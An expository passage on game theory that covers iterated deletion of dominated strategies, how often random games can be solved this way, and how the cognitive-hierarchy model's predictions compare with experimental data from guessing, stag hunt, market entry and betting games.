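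The strategy 1/2 survives because we have deleted the strategies that dominate it. Crescenzi compares this procedure with one in which a deleted strategy can still dominate others. Under that rule, 3/4 still dominates 1/2 after we delete 3/4, and every order of deletion ends with no strategies left. The rule makes the result of strict deletion independent of the order in all games. In finite games it changes nothing, because whatever a deleted strategy dominates, some surviving strategy dominates too.

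Deletion can also leave strategies that do not form an equilibrium of the original game, as in the game of naming a natural number. The same can happen in the reduced ultimatum game if Ann can demand any amount from 0 to 100, including fractions, and Bob can still reject only a demand for all 100. Every demand below 100 is strictly dominated by a slightly higher one, so Apt and Simon find that deletion leaves only the demand for 100, with both of Bob's replies to it. If Bob would reject that demand, Ann gets nothing. She has no other strategy after deletion, but in the original game she would do better with any positive demand below 100.

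#### Approximating an infinite game with finite ones

Khan and colleagues avoid these problems by replacing each player's infinite strategy set with a finite subset. They delete weakly dominated strategies in rounds and find an equilibrium of the remaining game. They then repeat this with larger subsets, so that every strategy is eventually included, and study the limits of these equilibria.

In one example, two shops open on a street one kilometre long. Ann can choose any location from 0 to 0.8 km, and Bob any location from 0.8 to 1 km. Customers are spread evenly along the street and go to the nearer shop. If both shops are at 0.8, each gets half the customers. For Bob, 0.8 strictly dominates every other location. After we delete the others, Ann gets (x + 0.8)/2 of the customers from a location x below 0.8, but only half from 0.8 itself. She does better by moving closer to Bob, as long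 as she doesn't reach him, so every location she could choose is dominated by another.

If Ann has only finitely many locations, one of those below 0.8 is the closest to it, and two rounds of deletion solve the game. As we add locations, her location approaches 0.8 and her share approaches 80%, but at 0.8 itself her share would drop to half.

To distinguish the two, Khan and colleagues use a broader notion of probability, which must add up correctly only over finitely many separate sets, not over infinitely many as ordinary probability must. Ann's strategy can then give probability 1 to every interval that runs up to 0.8 but excludes it, however short, and probability 0 to each single location. In the game where each player wants to name half the other's number, both players likewise choose numbers "just over" 0. Khan and colleagues prove that every game with bounded payoffs has at least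 one equilibrium of this kind.

But the method does not always select a single outcome. In a game that Abraham Wald described in 1945, Ann and Bob each name a positive whole number, and the higher number wins:

| | Bob: 1 | Bob: 2 | Bob: 3 | … |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ann: 1** | 0, 0 | −1, 1 | −1, 1 | … |
| **Ann: 2** | 1, −1 | 0, 0 | −1, 1 | … |
| **Ann: 3** | 1, −1 | 1, −1 | 0, 0 | … |
| **…** | … | … | … | … |

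In a game where Ann and an opponent each name a whole number and the higher number wins, each number weakly dominates the one before it, so every strategy is weakly dominated. If both players can only name numbers up to a million, naming a million is weakly dominant and they tie. If Ann can also name a million and one, she wins. Raising the limits does not settle which of these finite games is the right approximation of the infinite one. Khan and colleagues conclude that an infinite game is incomplete until we specify which large finite games it stands for.

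Deletion may also leave finite games unsolved. In a game from 1957 by Maurice Sion and Philip Wolfe, Ann and Bob each divide one unit of force between two battlefields, and Bob already has an extra half unit on the second. Ann gets −1 if Bob wins both, 1 if they win one each, and 0 if one is tied. When both players have the same finite list of divisions, deletion leaves each with three strategies, and the remaining game has no pure equilibrium. Ann's expected payoff in the mixed equilibrium is 0.4. If Bob's list lets him get closer than Ann to half a unit on the first battlefield while staying below it, deletion leaves two strategies each, and her expected payoff falls to 1/3.

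### How often deletion solves a random game

We can study how common solvable games are by filling in payoff tables at random. *Dominance Solvability in Random Games* (Alon, Rudov and Yariv, 2021) studies two-player games in which, for each strategy of the opponent, every ranking of a player's own strategies is equally likely. Drawing all the payoffs independently from one continuous distribution, such as the uniform distribution between 0 and 1, produces games of this kind.

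Their results concern strict dominance by pure strategies, but weak dominance would almost surely give the same answer, because the two differ only when payoffs tie. When payoffs are drawn independently from a continuous distribution, any two are equal with probability zero, and a finite table has only finitely many pairs.

A short calculation shows why large random games are rarely solvable. Suppose each player has n strategies. For one strategy to dominate another, it has to be better against all n strategies of the opponent, which has probability 1/2ⁿ. Each player has n(n − 1) ordered pairs of strategies, so the probability that we can delete anything at all is at most

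2n(n − 1)/2ⁿ.

When each player has 20 strategies, this is about 0.07%. Alon and colleagues simulated a million games of each size and found that fewer than 5% were solvable once both players had seven or more strategies.

#### When one player has only two strategies

Deletion does better when one player has few strategies, because domination then requires fewer comparisons. If Ann has two strategies and Bob has n, the probability that deletion solves the game is

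(1 − 1/4)(1 − 1/6)(1 − 1/8) … (1 − 1/(2n)).

| Bob's strategies | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Probability that the game is solvable** | 75% | 62.5% | 49% | 35% | 11% |

Alon and colleagues derive an equivalent formula from Stirling numbers, but we can also derive it directly. We order Bob's strategies from best to worst against Ann's top row. The j-th strategy is undominated only if it is better against the bottom row than all the earlier ones, which has probability 1/j.

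The game is solvable only if one of Ann's rows is better than the other against every strategy Bob has left. Once the worse row is deleted, Bob picks his best reply to the one that remains. Bob's j-th strategy prevents a given row from dominating only if that strategy is undominated and favours the other row, which has probability 1/(2j). These events are independent across j, so the given row dominates with probability (1 − 1/2)(1 − 1/4) … (1 − 1/(2n)). Either row could dominate, so we double this, which cancels the first factor of 1/2.

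For large n, the probability is close to 2/√(πn), so quadrupling the number of Bob's strategies roughly halves it. It falls faster if Ann has more strategies too. Alon and colleagues show that if she has m strategies and Bob has n, with m no larger than n, the probability shrinks like a power of 1/n, with an exponent that grows in proportion to m.

Deletion can make such a game much smaller even when it does not solve it. If Ann has two strategies and Bob has 1,000, an average of about 7.5 of Bob's are undominated. But if Ann's number of strategies is well above the base-2 logarithm of Bob's number, nearly all of his survive.

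#### Which obstacle matters most

The number of pure equilibria explains many of these failures, but not all. Alon and colleagues cite Imelda Powers's result that this number approximately follows a Poisson distribution with mean 1 in a large random game. *Finding a Nash equilibrium of a random win-lose game in expected polynomial time* (2025) notes that this also holds as the number of players grows.

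About 37% of large random games therefore have no pure equilibrium, and about 26% have two or more. Since there are almost surely no ties, all these equilibria are strict, and deletion cannot solve either group. The remaining 37% have exactly one pure equilibrium, but the share of these that deletion can solve also tends to zero because, as in Crawford's example, too few strategies can be deleted.

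Allowing mixed strategies to dominate makes more games solvable, but not many more. Alon and colleagues combine their results with work by Ting Pei and Satoru Takahashi to show that the probability of solvability is then at most (m + n − 1)/(mn). When each player has 100 strategies, this bound is about 2%. In simulations with uniform and normal payoffs, the actual probabilities were close to those for dominance by pure strategies.

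#### How many rounds solvable games need

Random games that are solvable tend to need many rounds. If Ann has two strategies, three rounds are always enough, and the average number needed approaches three as Bob's number of strategies grows. Usually Bob deletes first, then Ann, and then Bob chooses his best reply.

If both players have n strategies, deletion takes at most 2n − 2 rounds. In simulations, the average number of rounds rose almost in proportion to n. It exceeded three when each player had four strategies and seven when each had ten.

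### Why games with structure are different

The games economists study are not random, so Alon and colleagues also simulated games with particular structures. Constant-sum games, symmetric games and games in which both players have the same payoffs were solvable even less often than unrestricted random games. Games in which a player's best reply rises with the opponent's strategy were solvable somewhat more often, but still less than 2% of the time when each player had eight strategies. In a set of 86 symmetric three-by-three games from laboratory experiments, a smaller share were solvable than among random games of that size.

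All these comparisons use strict dominance, and the simulated games have no ties, so the results are weak evidence about auctions, votes and games played in stages, where the rules create ties. Ties make strict deletion less effective, but weak deletion can often still remove a strategy that sometimes ties with a better one.

One round of weak deletion solves the earlier second-price auction. If its two bidders can bid any whole number from 0 to 100, each has 101 strategies. But in a random game of the same size, the probability that we could delete even one strategy in the first round is less than one in 10²⁶.

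## What the cognitive-hierarchy model predicts in unsolvable games

The cognitive-hierarchy model gives a prediction for every finite game, because a player at any level can find a best reply to the levels below. In some games that deletion cannot solve, play still converges to a Nash equilibrium as τ grows. In others, choices cycle from one level to the next, and at best the average across the population approaches an equilibrium.

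### Choosing between equilibria in the stag hunt

Camerer and colleagues describe a stag hunt for any number of players. A player who hunts hare always gets x, which is between 0 and 1. A player who hunts stag gets 1 if everyone else does too and 0 otherwise. Everyone hunting stag is a strict equilibrium, and so is everyone hunting hare.

With two players, a level-1 player thinks the other will hunt stag with probability 1/2. Stag then has an expected payoff of 0.5, so the player chooses it if x is below 0.5. Players at level 2 and above think that some opponents are at level 1 and certain to hunt stag, which makes stag even more attractive. If x is above 0.5, the same reasoning leads every player above level 0 to hunt hare.

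When τ = 1.5, 89% of the population makes the same choice, and only half of the level-0 players choose differently. The 89% share approaches 100% as τ grows, so play converges to a strict equilibrium even though deletion removes no strategies.

With three players, a level-1 player thinks there is a 1/4 chance that both others will hunt stag, so he hunts stag only if x is below 0.25. With ten players, x has to be below 1/512. If x is 0.4, the model predicts that most people hunt stag in pairs and hare in groups of three. Camerer and colleagues note that larger groups end up in the worse equilibrium more often in experiments.

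The two-player result does not depend on the Poisson distribution. Gracia-Lázaro, Floría and Moreno prove in *Cognitive hierarchy theory and two-person games* (2016) that in a two-player stag hunt, players at every level above 1 choose the same action as level-1 players, whatever proportions they believe the lower levels make up.

However, the result depends on how level-0 players behave. In the earlier stag hunt, hunting hare yields 3 and a successful stag hunt yields 4. Hunting stag averages 2 against a level-0 player who chooses each action half the time, so the model predicts hare, even though both players would prefer to hunt stag together. If level-0 players hunted stag more than three-quarters of the time, every higher level would hunt stag too.

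### A game in which the levels cycle

In the next game, Ann wants her coin to match Bob's, and she gains more when both show heads. Bob wants the coins to differ.

| | Bob: heads | Bob: tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann: heads** | 2, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **Ann: tails** | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

The game has no pure equilibrium, so deletion cannot solve it. In its only equilibrium, Ann shows heads half the time and Bob shows heads a third of the time. With τ = 1.5, the cognitive-hierarchy model gives these choices:

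- **Level 1.** Ann expects 1 from heads and 0.5 from tails, so she shows heads. Bob is indifferent and tosses a coin.
- **Levels 2 and 3.** Ann still thinks Bob shows heads more than a third of the time, so she shows heads. Bob expects heads from her and shows tails.
- **Level 4 and above.** Ann now thinks Bob shows heads only 30% of the time or less, so she switches to tails. Bob still shows tails, because most of the lower-level Anns show heads.

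Across the population, Ann shows heads about 82% of the time and Bob about 28%.

A larger τ makes Ann switch sooner. At level 3, she gives weights proportional to 1, τ and τ²/2 to Bob's levels 0, 1 and 2. The first two show heads half the time and the third never does, so she thinks the probability of heads is

[(1 + τ)/2] / (1 + τ + τ²/2).

This is below 1/3 when τ² > 1 + τ, which requires τ to be above about 1.618, the golden ratio. Bob eventually responds to Ann's switch by changing to heads, which gives her a reason to switch back. With τ = 20, both players change sides several times:

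| | Levels that show heads | Levels that show tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann** | 1–2, 5–6, 9–11, 15–20 | 3–4, 7–8, 12–14, 21 and above |
| **Bob** | 4–5, 8–9, 14–16, 29 and above | 2–3, 6–7, 10–13, 17–28 |

Bob tosses a coin at level 1, as before. No level above that randomises, so none of them plays the equilibrium. The population averages are about 47% heads for Ann and 19% for Bob. Ann's average is much closer to equilibrium than it was at τ = 1.5, but Bob's is further away.

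At moderate τ, the cognitive-hierarchy model can describe people's choices better than equilibrium does, even when its predictions are far from equilibrium. Camerer and colleagues discuss a zero-sum game in which one strategy never gives the row player a positive payoff. In equilibrium, the row player chooses it 67% of the time. The model predicts 50%, and people chose it 28% of the time. For the column player's most common strategy, the equilibrium share is 67%, while the model predicts 84% and people chose it 83% of the time. Camerer and colleagues picked this game because the model's advantage over equilibrium was typical of the 22 games with mixed equilibria in their data.

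### Beliefs as a running average

To see why the levels cycle, we can write each level's belief in terms of the one before. Let P_k be the opponent's play at level k, and let B_k be a level-k player's belief about the opponent. As in the proof that higher levels stay at an equilibrium, a player one level up keeps the old belief with weight F(k − 1)/F(k) and gives the remaining weight, f(k)/F(k), to level k. Therefore

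B_{k+1} = B_k + [f(k)/F(k)] (P_k − B_k).

Each belief therefore moves a fraction f(k)/F(k) of the way from the previous belief towards the latest level's play. As k grows, the belief approaches average play in the whole population.

Fictitious play, which George Brown introduced in 1951, follows almost the same rule. In each round, each player chooses a best reply to the frequencies of the other's past choices. *On the Rate of Convergence of Fictitious Play* (Brandt, Fischer and Harrenstein, 2013) explains that we can treat this as learning from repeated play or as two people reasoning through the rounds in their heads. Every round counts equally, so the step in round k is about 1/k.

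The cognitive-hierarchy model coincides with fictitious play if levels 0 to K are equally common. Level k's share of the players at levels 0 to k is then f(k)/F(k) = 1/(k + 1), and each level makes the choice that fictitious play would make in the corresponding round, provided that fictitious play starts from uniform play and breaks ties in the same way.

With a Poisson distribution and a large τ, the steps are close to 1 at low levels, because each level is far more common than all the lower ones together. Early choices therefore lose their influence much faster than in fictitious play. Brandt and colleagues illustrate how slow fictitious play can be with a zero-sum game in which players choose a, b or c. Strategy b wins 1 from a, and c wins a small amount from either. Strict deletion leaves only c. But if the small amount is 0.001 and both players start with a, they choose b for about 1,000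 rounds before trying c. In the cognitive-hierarchy model with τ = 10, all players at level 5 or above choose c, and they make up 97% of the population.

### When average play approaches an equilibrium

Convergence is easiest to prove when a strategy becomes less attractive as more people choose it. In the market entry game of Camerer and colleagues, very many firms each decide whether to enter a market. Entering pays 1 if the share of firms that enter is below the demand d, and 0 if it is above. Staying out pays 0.5. In equilibrium, a share d of the firms enter.

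A firm enters if it believes that fewer than a share d of the others will. With τ = 1.5 and d = 0.3, level 1 firms stay out because they expect half the others to enter. Level 2 firms expect only 20% to enter, so they enter. Level 3 firms expect 45% to enter, so they stay out, as do firms at every higher level. In total, 36% of firms enter, a little above the demand of 30%.

The recursion implies that entry approaches d as τ grows. The next level enters if the belief is below d, which raises the belief, and stays out if it is above d, which lowers it. The belief therefore always moves towards d and can overshoot by at most one step.

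The argument starts at a level with about 1% of the population below it. If beliefs stayed below d from there upwards, all those levels would enter and total entry would be about 99%. Beliefs approach total entry as the level rises, so they would eventually exceed d unless d is close to 1. By the same reasoning, beliefs cannot stay above d. They must therefore cross d, and after that they stay within one step of it. Steps shrink as the level rises, and the step at the starting level is about 2.7/√τ, which tends to zero as τ grows.

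Camerer and colleagues suggest that the cognitive-hierarchy model behaves as if firms decided one after another, with higher-level firms correcting the mistakes of lower-level ones. This could explain why entry in experiments rises steadily with demand even though participants cannot communicate. The level-k model lacks this correction, so odd-level firms enter only if demand is above one-half and even-level firms enter only if it is below.

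The same argument applies to the Battle of the Sexes. Ann chooses her favourite venue if she thinks the probability that Bob insists on his own is below 2/3, and Bob reasons the same way. As τ grows, each player's average probability of choosing their own favourite approaches 2/3. Play therefore approaches the mixed equilibrium, in which they meet only 44% of the time, even though both would prefer either of the strict equilibria.

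In the snowdrift game, two drivers each decide whether to help clear the road. Each does better by helping if the other does not, and by not helping if the other does. Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues show that a player's choice depends on a single ratio, m, which is the gain from helping when the other does not help, divided by the gain from not helping when the other helps. A level-1 player helps if m is above 1. With the Poisson distribution, a level-2 player helps if m is between 1/(1 + 2τ) and 1, or above 1 + 2τ. Each further level can divide the range of m again, and the boundaries depend on how common the levels are. In the stag hunt, neither the player's level nor how common each level is affects the choice.

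#### A sketch for zero-sum games

With more strategies, beliefs can circle an equilibrium instead of just crossing it. Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that average play in fictitious play still converges to the set of equilibria in any finite two-player zero-sum game. Her theorem does not cover Poisson levels, and the following argument is only a sketch of why average play may converge in that case too.

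For any pair of beliefs, let V be the most Ann can expect against Bob's average play, minus the least to which Bob can hold her given her own average play. V is never negative, and it is zero exactly when the two averages form an equilibrium. Suppose Ann's current best reply is p and Bob's is q. The next level adds these choices to the averages with a weight of s = f(k)/F(k). As long as p and q remain best replies, each of the two amounts in V keeps a weight of 1 − s and gains s times Ann's payoff from (p, q). The added terms cancel, so V shrinks by a factor of

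1 − s = F(k − 1)/F(k).

Multiplying these factors from level j upwards gives F(j − 1), the share of players below level j. If that share is 1%, V ends up at about 1% of its value at level j. But a step can change a player's best reply, and then the terms do not cancel exactly. A full proof would have to show that these errors vanish as the steps become small.

Ann and Bob's coin game is not zero-sum, but it has the same best replies as a zero-sum game in which Ann gets 1.5 if both show heads, 1 if both show tails, −0.5 if only Bob shows heads, and 0 if only she does. In the zero-sum version, V falls from 0.40 at τ = 1.5 to 0.26 at τ = 20. V falls slowly because the step at levels near τ is about 0.8/√τ. When τ = 20, the step at level 20 is still 16%, and the step at level τ doesn't fall to 1% until τ is about 6,400.

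Average play may approach the set of equilibria without settling on one of them. Moon (2026), in *Zero-Sum Fictitious Play Cannot Converge to a Point*, studies zero-sum games where one player has a region of equilibrium strategies. In one game, a player with two options can choose the first with any probability from 1/4 to 3/4 in equilibrium. If every strategy in the region gives positive probability to all of the player's options, and average play starts outside the region, fictitious play never converges to a single point, however players break ties. In the cognitive-hierarchy model, average play might similarly keep shifting from one equilibrium to another as τ grows.

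#### Shapley's game

Lloyd Shapley showed in 1964 that fictitious play does not always approach an equilibrium. In a standard version of his counterexample, Ann and Bob each choose A, B or C. Ann gets 1 if they choose the same letter, Bob gets 1 if he chooses the letter after Ann's (A follows C), and all other payoffs are 0. The only equilibrium is for both to choose each letter with probability 1/3, but in fictitious play the players can cycle through the letters in ever longer runs, so the frequencies of their choices never settle.

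The argument for zero-sum games does not apply, because one player's gain is no longer the other's loss. According to Brandt and colleagues, Shapley observed that fictitious play can fail only in games that combine coordination with competition.

If level 0 is uniform, the cognitive-hierarchy model avoids the problem in this exact game. Everyone starts at the equilibrium, so players at every level are indifferent and continue to choose uniformly. But if we raise Ann's payoff from (A, A) and Bob's payoff from (C, A) to 1.1, both choose A at level 1. If τ is large, the choices at the next levels are (A, B), (B, B), (B, C), (C, C), (C, A) and then (A, A) again. The runs of repeated choices become longer as each new level changes beliefs less, as in fictitious play. Average play for a given τ may therefore depend on where in the cycle most of the population is. This suggests that average play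 might not converge, but does not prove it.

Choices in experiments on repeated play look less extreme. In *A Simple Test of Learning Theory*, Engle-Warnick and Hopkins (2006) had fixed pairs play one of two kinds of three-strategy game 100 times. A version of fictitious play with some randomness predicts that play settles down in one kind but can cycle indefinitely in the other. People's choices cycled in both, but their averages over time were close to equilibrium. One explanation is that people give more weight to recent rounds, so their beliefs can keep cycling while the average of all past choices converges. This explanation does not apply directly to the cognitive-hierarchy model, because the highest levels' belief in that model is the population average itself.

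### Equilibrium strategies that no level chooses

In some games, the model misses an equilibrium strategy that many people use. Camerer and colleagues found three examples in the data from Stahl and Wilson's *On Players' Models of Other Players* (1995), an experiment on symmetric games with three strategies. Players often chose the equilibrium strategy in games 2, 6 and 8, but in the model, players who do any steps of thinking never choose it, and level-0 players choose it a third of the time.

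The best-fitting value of τ in each of the three games is therefore zero, which means the model predicts that everyone chooses at random. Fitting one value of τ to all the experiment's games also gives zero, because these three outweigh the rest. Camerer and colleagues left these three games out to get their estimate of 1.54, so it describes only the games in which the model had some chance of working.

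They suggest two changes to the model. First, some level-0 players could choose the equilibrium strategy. If enough did, level 1 and every higher level would choose it too. Second, players could recognise that others think as far ahead as they do. A player who expects others at the same level to choose the equilibrium strategy may have a reason to choose it as well.

### Games with many players

The model's predictions can also move away from equilibrium as the number of players grows. In *Inclusive Cognitive Hierarchy*, Koriyama and Ozkes (2020) study what they call expansive games, in which a player's response to the average choice of the others grows without limit as more players join.

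One example is competition between firms that choose how much to produce, where the price falls in proportion to total output. If the other firms together produce one more unit than in equilibrium, a firm's best reply is to produce half a unit less. Suppose there are 21 firms and level-0 firms each produce one unit above equilibrium on average. A level-1 firm expects 20 extra units from the others and produces 10 units below equilibrium. With τ = 1.5, a level-2 firm thinks 40% of the others are at level 0 and 60% at level 1. It expects the others to produce an average of 5.6 units below equilibrium, or 112 in total, so it produces 56 units above equilibrium.

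Koriyama and Ozkes prove that play at every level above 0 moves ever further from the symmetric equilibrium as the number of players grows, unless average level-0 play equals it. The same happens in the level-k model. The proof allows strategies of any size, but real firms cannot produce negative quantities, so in practice they would jump between extremes. The theorem keeps the distribution of levels fixed while the number of players grows, so it does not describe what happens as τ grows. It also does not apply to the guessing game, where a player's response to the average guess stays bounded.

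To prevent the divergence, Koriyama and Ozkes let players expect some others at their own level. A level-k player in this inclusive model believes that the others are at levels 0 to k, in their true proportions. A level-1 firm then knows that other level-1 firms will also cut production, so it cuts less. The table shows how far output is from equilibrium when τ = 1.5 and level-0 firms each produce one unit too much.

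| | 21 firms | 201 firms |
|---|---|---|
| **Original model, level 1** | −10 | −100 |
| **Original model, level 2** | +56 | +5,960 |
| **Inclusive model, level 1** | −0.57 | −0.66 |
| **Inclusive model, level 2** | −0.10 | −0.01 |

As the number of firms grows, level 1 stays a bounded distance from equilibrium in the inclusive model, and every higher level converges to it.

Koriyama and Ozkes tested the models in a voting experiment with 140 people. Each member of a group of 5, 9 or 19 saw ten cards drawn from a box, and the group then decided by majority vote whether the box was mostly blue or mostly yellow. In the main rounds, a correct blue decision paid 900 points and a correct yellow one paid 200. A vote matters only when the others are evenly split, so a player who thinks the others lean too far towards blue should lean towards yellow, more strongly in a larger group.

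If level-0 players always vote blue, the original model predicts that level-1 players always vote yellow. Nobody did so in the rounds with unequal payoffs, and most people leaned slightly towards blue. In groups of five, the inclusive model fit best, with a log likelihood of −191, compared with −223 for Nash equilibrium with random errors and −366 for the original model. Other assumptions about level 0 improved the original model's log likelihood to −240 at best, still worse than the inclusive model's worst result of −226.

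The comparison is limited because Koriyama and Ozkes allowed no levels above 2, to keep the computation manageable, and chose a game in which the original model should do badly. Their result also contrasts with Camerer and colleagues' finding that letting players recognise others at their own level worsened the fit.

The inclusive model also gives up the simple calculation from one level to the next. A level-1 firm's output y, measured from equilibrium, now appears on both sides of the equation:

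y = −[(n − 1)/2] × (1 + τy)/(1 + τ).

This is a fixed-point problem, because the output must be a best reply to a belief that already includes it. Here the solution is easy to find, but in general we have to solve a small equilibrium problem at every level. Koriyama and Ozkes give conditions under which each level has exactly one solution. One condition is that a player's best reply rises by less than one unit when all the others raise their strategies by one.

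Without such conditions, the inclusive model may no longer select between the two equilibria of the stag hunt. With two players and τ = 1.5, a level-1 player assigns a 40% probability to the other player being level 0 and 60% to level 1. The other player then hunts stag with probability 80% if level-1 players hunt stag, and 20% if they hunt hare. Both choices are therefore consistent at level 1 for any x between 0.2 and 0.8.

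## How people play games that deletion solves

The convergence claim applies to very large values of τ. In the four-stage centipede game, for example, both players reach the equilibrium only if τ is above about 20. Experimental estimates of τ are usually between 1 and 2, so convergence is a poor guide to how people play a game for the first time.

### Estimates of τ

Camerer and colleagues estimated τ from 24 sets of guessing-game data. For each set, they chose the value that brought the model's average guess closest to the actual average. The median estimate is 1.30 and the mean is 1.61. (The paper's introduction calls 1.61 the median, but it is the mean of the individual estimates.) The table lists some of the samples in which the equilibrium guess is 0.

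| Sample | People | Average guess | τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Game theorists** | 136 | 19.1 | 3.7 |
| **Caltech students** | 42 | 23.0 | 3.0 |
| **Portfolio managers** | 26 | 24.3 | 2.8 |
| **Economics PhDs** | 16 | 27.4 | 2.3 |
| **US high-school students** | 52 | 32.5 | 1.6 |
| **80-year-olds** | 33 | 37.0 | 1.1 |
| **German students** | 66 | 37.2 | 1.1 |
| **Chief executives** | 20 | 37.9 | 1.0 |

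The game theorists came closest to the equilibrium, and their most common guess was 0. But even when τ is 3.7, about half the population is at level 3 or below, compared with 93% when τ is 1.5.

Camerer and colleagues also made 60 separate estimates of τ from games of other kinds, including market entry and games with mixed equilibria. The median was 1.55, and the middle half lay between 0.98 and 2.21. To test whether one value carries over to new games, they estimated τ from four of their five data sets and used it to predict the fifth, repeating this for each data set. The predictions had a smaller average squared error than Nash equilibrium in all five cases, but only slightly smaller in the market entry games. Their estimates of a common τ leave out the three Stahl–Wilson games that the model cannot explain.

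Guesses have changed little in three decades. The first-round average in Nagel's 1995 experiment was 36.7. *Revisiting the Intra-Team Communication Method to Elicit Level-k Reasoning in Beauty Contests* (Wang, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of 36.6 among 72 students at the University of Virginia. ChessBase's *6000 chess players took part in our beauty contest* reports an average of 32.2 among about 6,000 chess players, close to the average for the American high-school students.

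Wang and colleagues studied how people reason by having students play in teams of two. Each student sent their partner a suggested number and a message arguing for it. Research assistants who read the messages judged 11 of the 72 students to be clearly at level 0, and those students' numbers did not differ significantly from a uniform distribution. Only eight students used iterated dominance, and three identified 0 as the equilibrium.

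In a second game, where players picked one of ten numbered boxes, the assistants put 31 students at level 0. Their choices were far from uniform, and the other students had wrong beliefs about them. A single description of level 0 therefore does not fit both games, which matters because level-0 play can determine which equilibrium the model converges to.

The model also allows no mistakes above level 0. *Heterogeneous Quantal Response Equilibrium and Cognitive Hierarchies* (Rogers, Palfrey and Camerer, 2008) compared it with models in which people choose better strategies more often than worse ones but don't always choose the best. The models fitted about equally well in most of the games. However, the data contained significant evidence of such mistakes, and in some games people underestimated how skilled others were.

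The earlier counterexample, in which play converges to (y, a), would change if people responded noisily to payoffs. Ann gains very little by choosing y over x when τ is large, so a noisy player in her role would be about as likely to choose x as y.

### One round of weak deletion

In the two-person guessing game with a multiplier of two-thirds, 0 is weakly dominant, so it is a best choice whatever a player expects the other person to do. In the cognitive-hierarchy model, all players above level 0 name 0, and they make up 78% of the population if τ is 1.5.

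Far fewer people name 0. In Grosskopf and Nagel's experiment with first-year students in Barcelona, 13 out of 132 named 0 on their first attempt, and 28 named a number above 50. Professionals did better, but *The two-person beauty contest* (Grosskopf and Nagel, 2008) found that a large majority of them still missed the dominant strategy. *Three Very Simple Games and What It Takes to Solve Them* (Rydval, Ortmann and Ostatnický, 2008) reports that 37% of economic researchers at conferences named 0. To produce these shares, τ would have to be about 0.10 for the students and 0.46 for the researchers.

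Camerer and colleagues ran the two-person game with 24 students at Caltech and 24 at Pasadena City College. The average numbers named were 21.7 and 54.2, respectively. In three-person games, where 0 is not dominant, the averages were 21.5 and 47.5. More people named 0 in the two-person game, but far fewer than the model predicts.

Grosskopf and Nagel had another 36 students begin with a game played in groups of 18. These students' first guesses did not differ significantly from those of students who began with the two-person game. This suggests that most students did not notice that the problem is simpler with only one opponent.

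*Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (Barak and Costa-Gomes, 2025) reports similar results from 72 students who played two versions of the two-person game. Six named 0 in both versions, and another ten named it in one. Yet when the students saw everyone else's numbers in a nine-player game, 82% found a best reply. Most could therefore do the arithmetic but had difficulty comparing numbers without knowing what the other player would choose.

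#### Do people understand the rules?

Rydval and colleagues reduced the game to two or three players who choose from two or three numbers, with a target of half the average. With two players and the numbers 0 and 1, there are only four possible outcomes, and 0 is strictly dominant. Each person played one game and wrote down their reasoning.

About a third of people gave reasons consistent with dominance, and all of them chose 0. Nearly two-thirds gave reasons that were inconsistent with it, though a quarter of these people still chose 0. Typically, players who made a mistake expected the other player to choose 1 and chose 1 themselves to share the prize, when choosing 0 would have won all of it. Most errors came from misunderstanding how choices led to payoffs, and people with weaker working memory made more of them.

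Chou, McConnell and colleagues (2008), in *The control of game form recognition in experiments*, also blame the way experimenters present the game. When the description was abstract, some participants did not recognise how choices, outcomes and payoffs were related. When the researchers put an equivalent game in a familiar setting, people did choose the weakly dominant strategy.

People also find the equilibrium more often when the game is shown in pictures. Brocas and Carrillo (2020), in *The evolution of choice and learning in the two-person beauty contest game*, used a graphical version with participants from kindergarten age to adulthood. On the first try, 17.9% of five-year-olds and 61.4% of ten-year-olds played the equilibrium, and the share levelled off after age ten. Ten-year-olds with pictures therefore did much better than university students with numbers. The low shares in the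 numerical game partly reflect how hard its rules are to grasp, so they do not show that people rarely reject dominated strategies in general.

### Several rounds

Games that need more rounds show where people stop. In one of the games that Miguel Costa-Gomes, Vincent Crawford and Bruno Broseta used, reported by Camerer and colleagues, Ann has four strategies and Bob has two:

| | Bob: L | Bob: R | Share of Anns |
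|---|---|---|---|
| **Ann: first** | 45, 66 | 82, 31 | 92% |
| **Ann: second** | 22, 14 | 57, 55 | 0% |
| **Ann: third** | 30, 42 | 28, 37 | 0% |
| **Ann: fourth** | 15, 60 | 61, 88 | 8% |
| **Share of Bobs** | 64% | 36% | |

Ann's first strategy strictly dominates her others, and 92% of people in her position chose it. Once the first round of deletion removes her other strategies, Bob's best choice is L, which gives him 66 instead of 31. But 36% of people in Bob's position chose R, which has a higher average payoff against random play (52.75 versus 45.5).

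#### Guessing games between 100 and 200

Players showed little sign of even one step of reasoning in the guessing games with multipliers of 1.1 and 1.3 that Ho, Camerer and Weigelt ran with groups of seven. Deletion leaves only 200, but the average guesses were 152.1 and 150.0. Random guesses would average 150, and a level-1 player facing a multiplier of 1.3 would guess close to 200. The estimates of τ, the average number of reasoning steps, are 0.10 and zero.

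When the same researchers used a multiplier of 0.7 and guesses from 0 to 100, the average guess was 38.9 and τ was 1.0. Camerer and colleagues suggest that people have trouble seeing that they should guess very high numbers when the multiplier is above 1. If so, τ depends on how easily people see the logic of the game, as well as on how many steps of reasoning they can do.

#### A bet that nobody should make

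A betting game that Sovik ran in 2000 has four equally likely states, A to D. If Ann and Bob both agree to bet, Ann wins 32 in state A, loses 28 in B, wins 20 in C and loses 16 in D. Bob gets the opposite. If either refuses, neither wins or loses anything. Before deciding, Ann learns only whether the state is in the pair A and B or the pair C and D. Bob learns whether it is A, one of B and C, or D.

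Weak deletion rules out all mutual bets in four rounds:

- **Round 1.** Bob refuses in A, where he can only lose, and bets in D, where he can only win.
- **Round 2.** If Ann knows the state is A or B, she can no longer win, because Bob refuses in A. She refuses.
- **Round 3.** If Bob knows the state is B or C, he could win only in B, where Ann now refuses. He refuses too.
- **Round 4.** If Ann knows the state is C or D, Bob refuses in C and bets in D, where she would lose. She refuses.

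Camerer and colleagues compared people's first decisions with the model's predictions for τ = 1.5:

| Player and information | Round that settles the choice | Share who bet | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Bob: A** | 1 | 0% | 12% |
| **Bob: D** | 1 | 100% | 89% |
| **Ann: A or B** | 2 | 77% | 46% |
| **Bob: B or C** | 3 | 83% | 72% |
| **Ann: C or D** | 4 | 53% | 89% |

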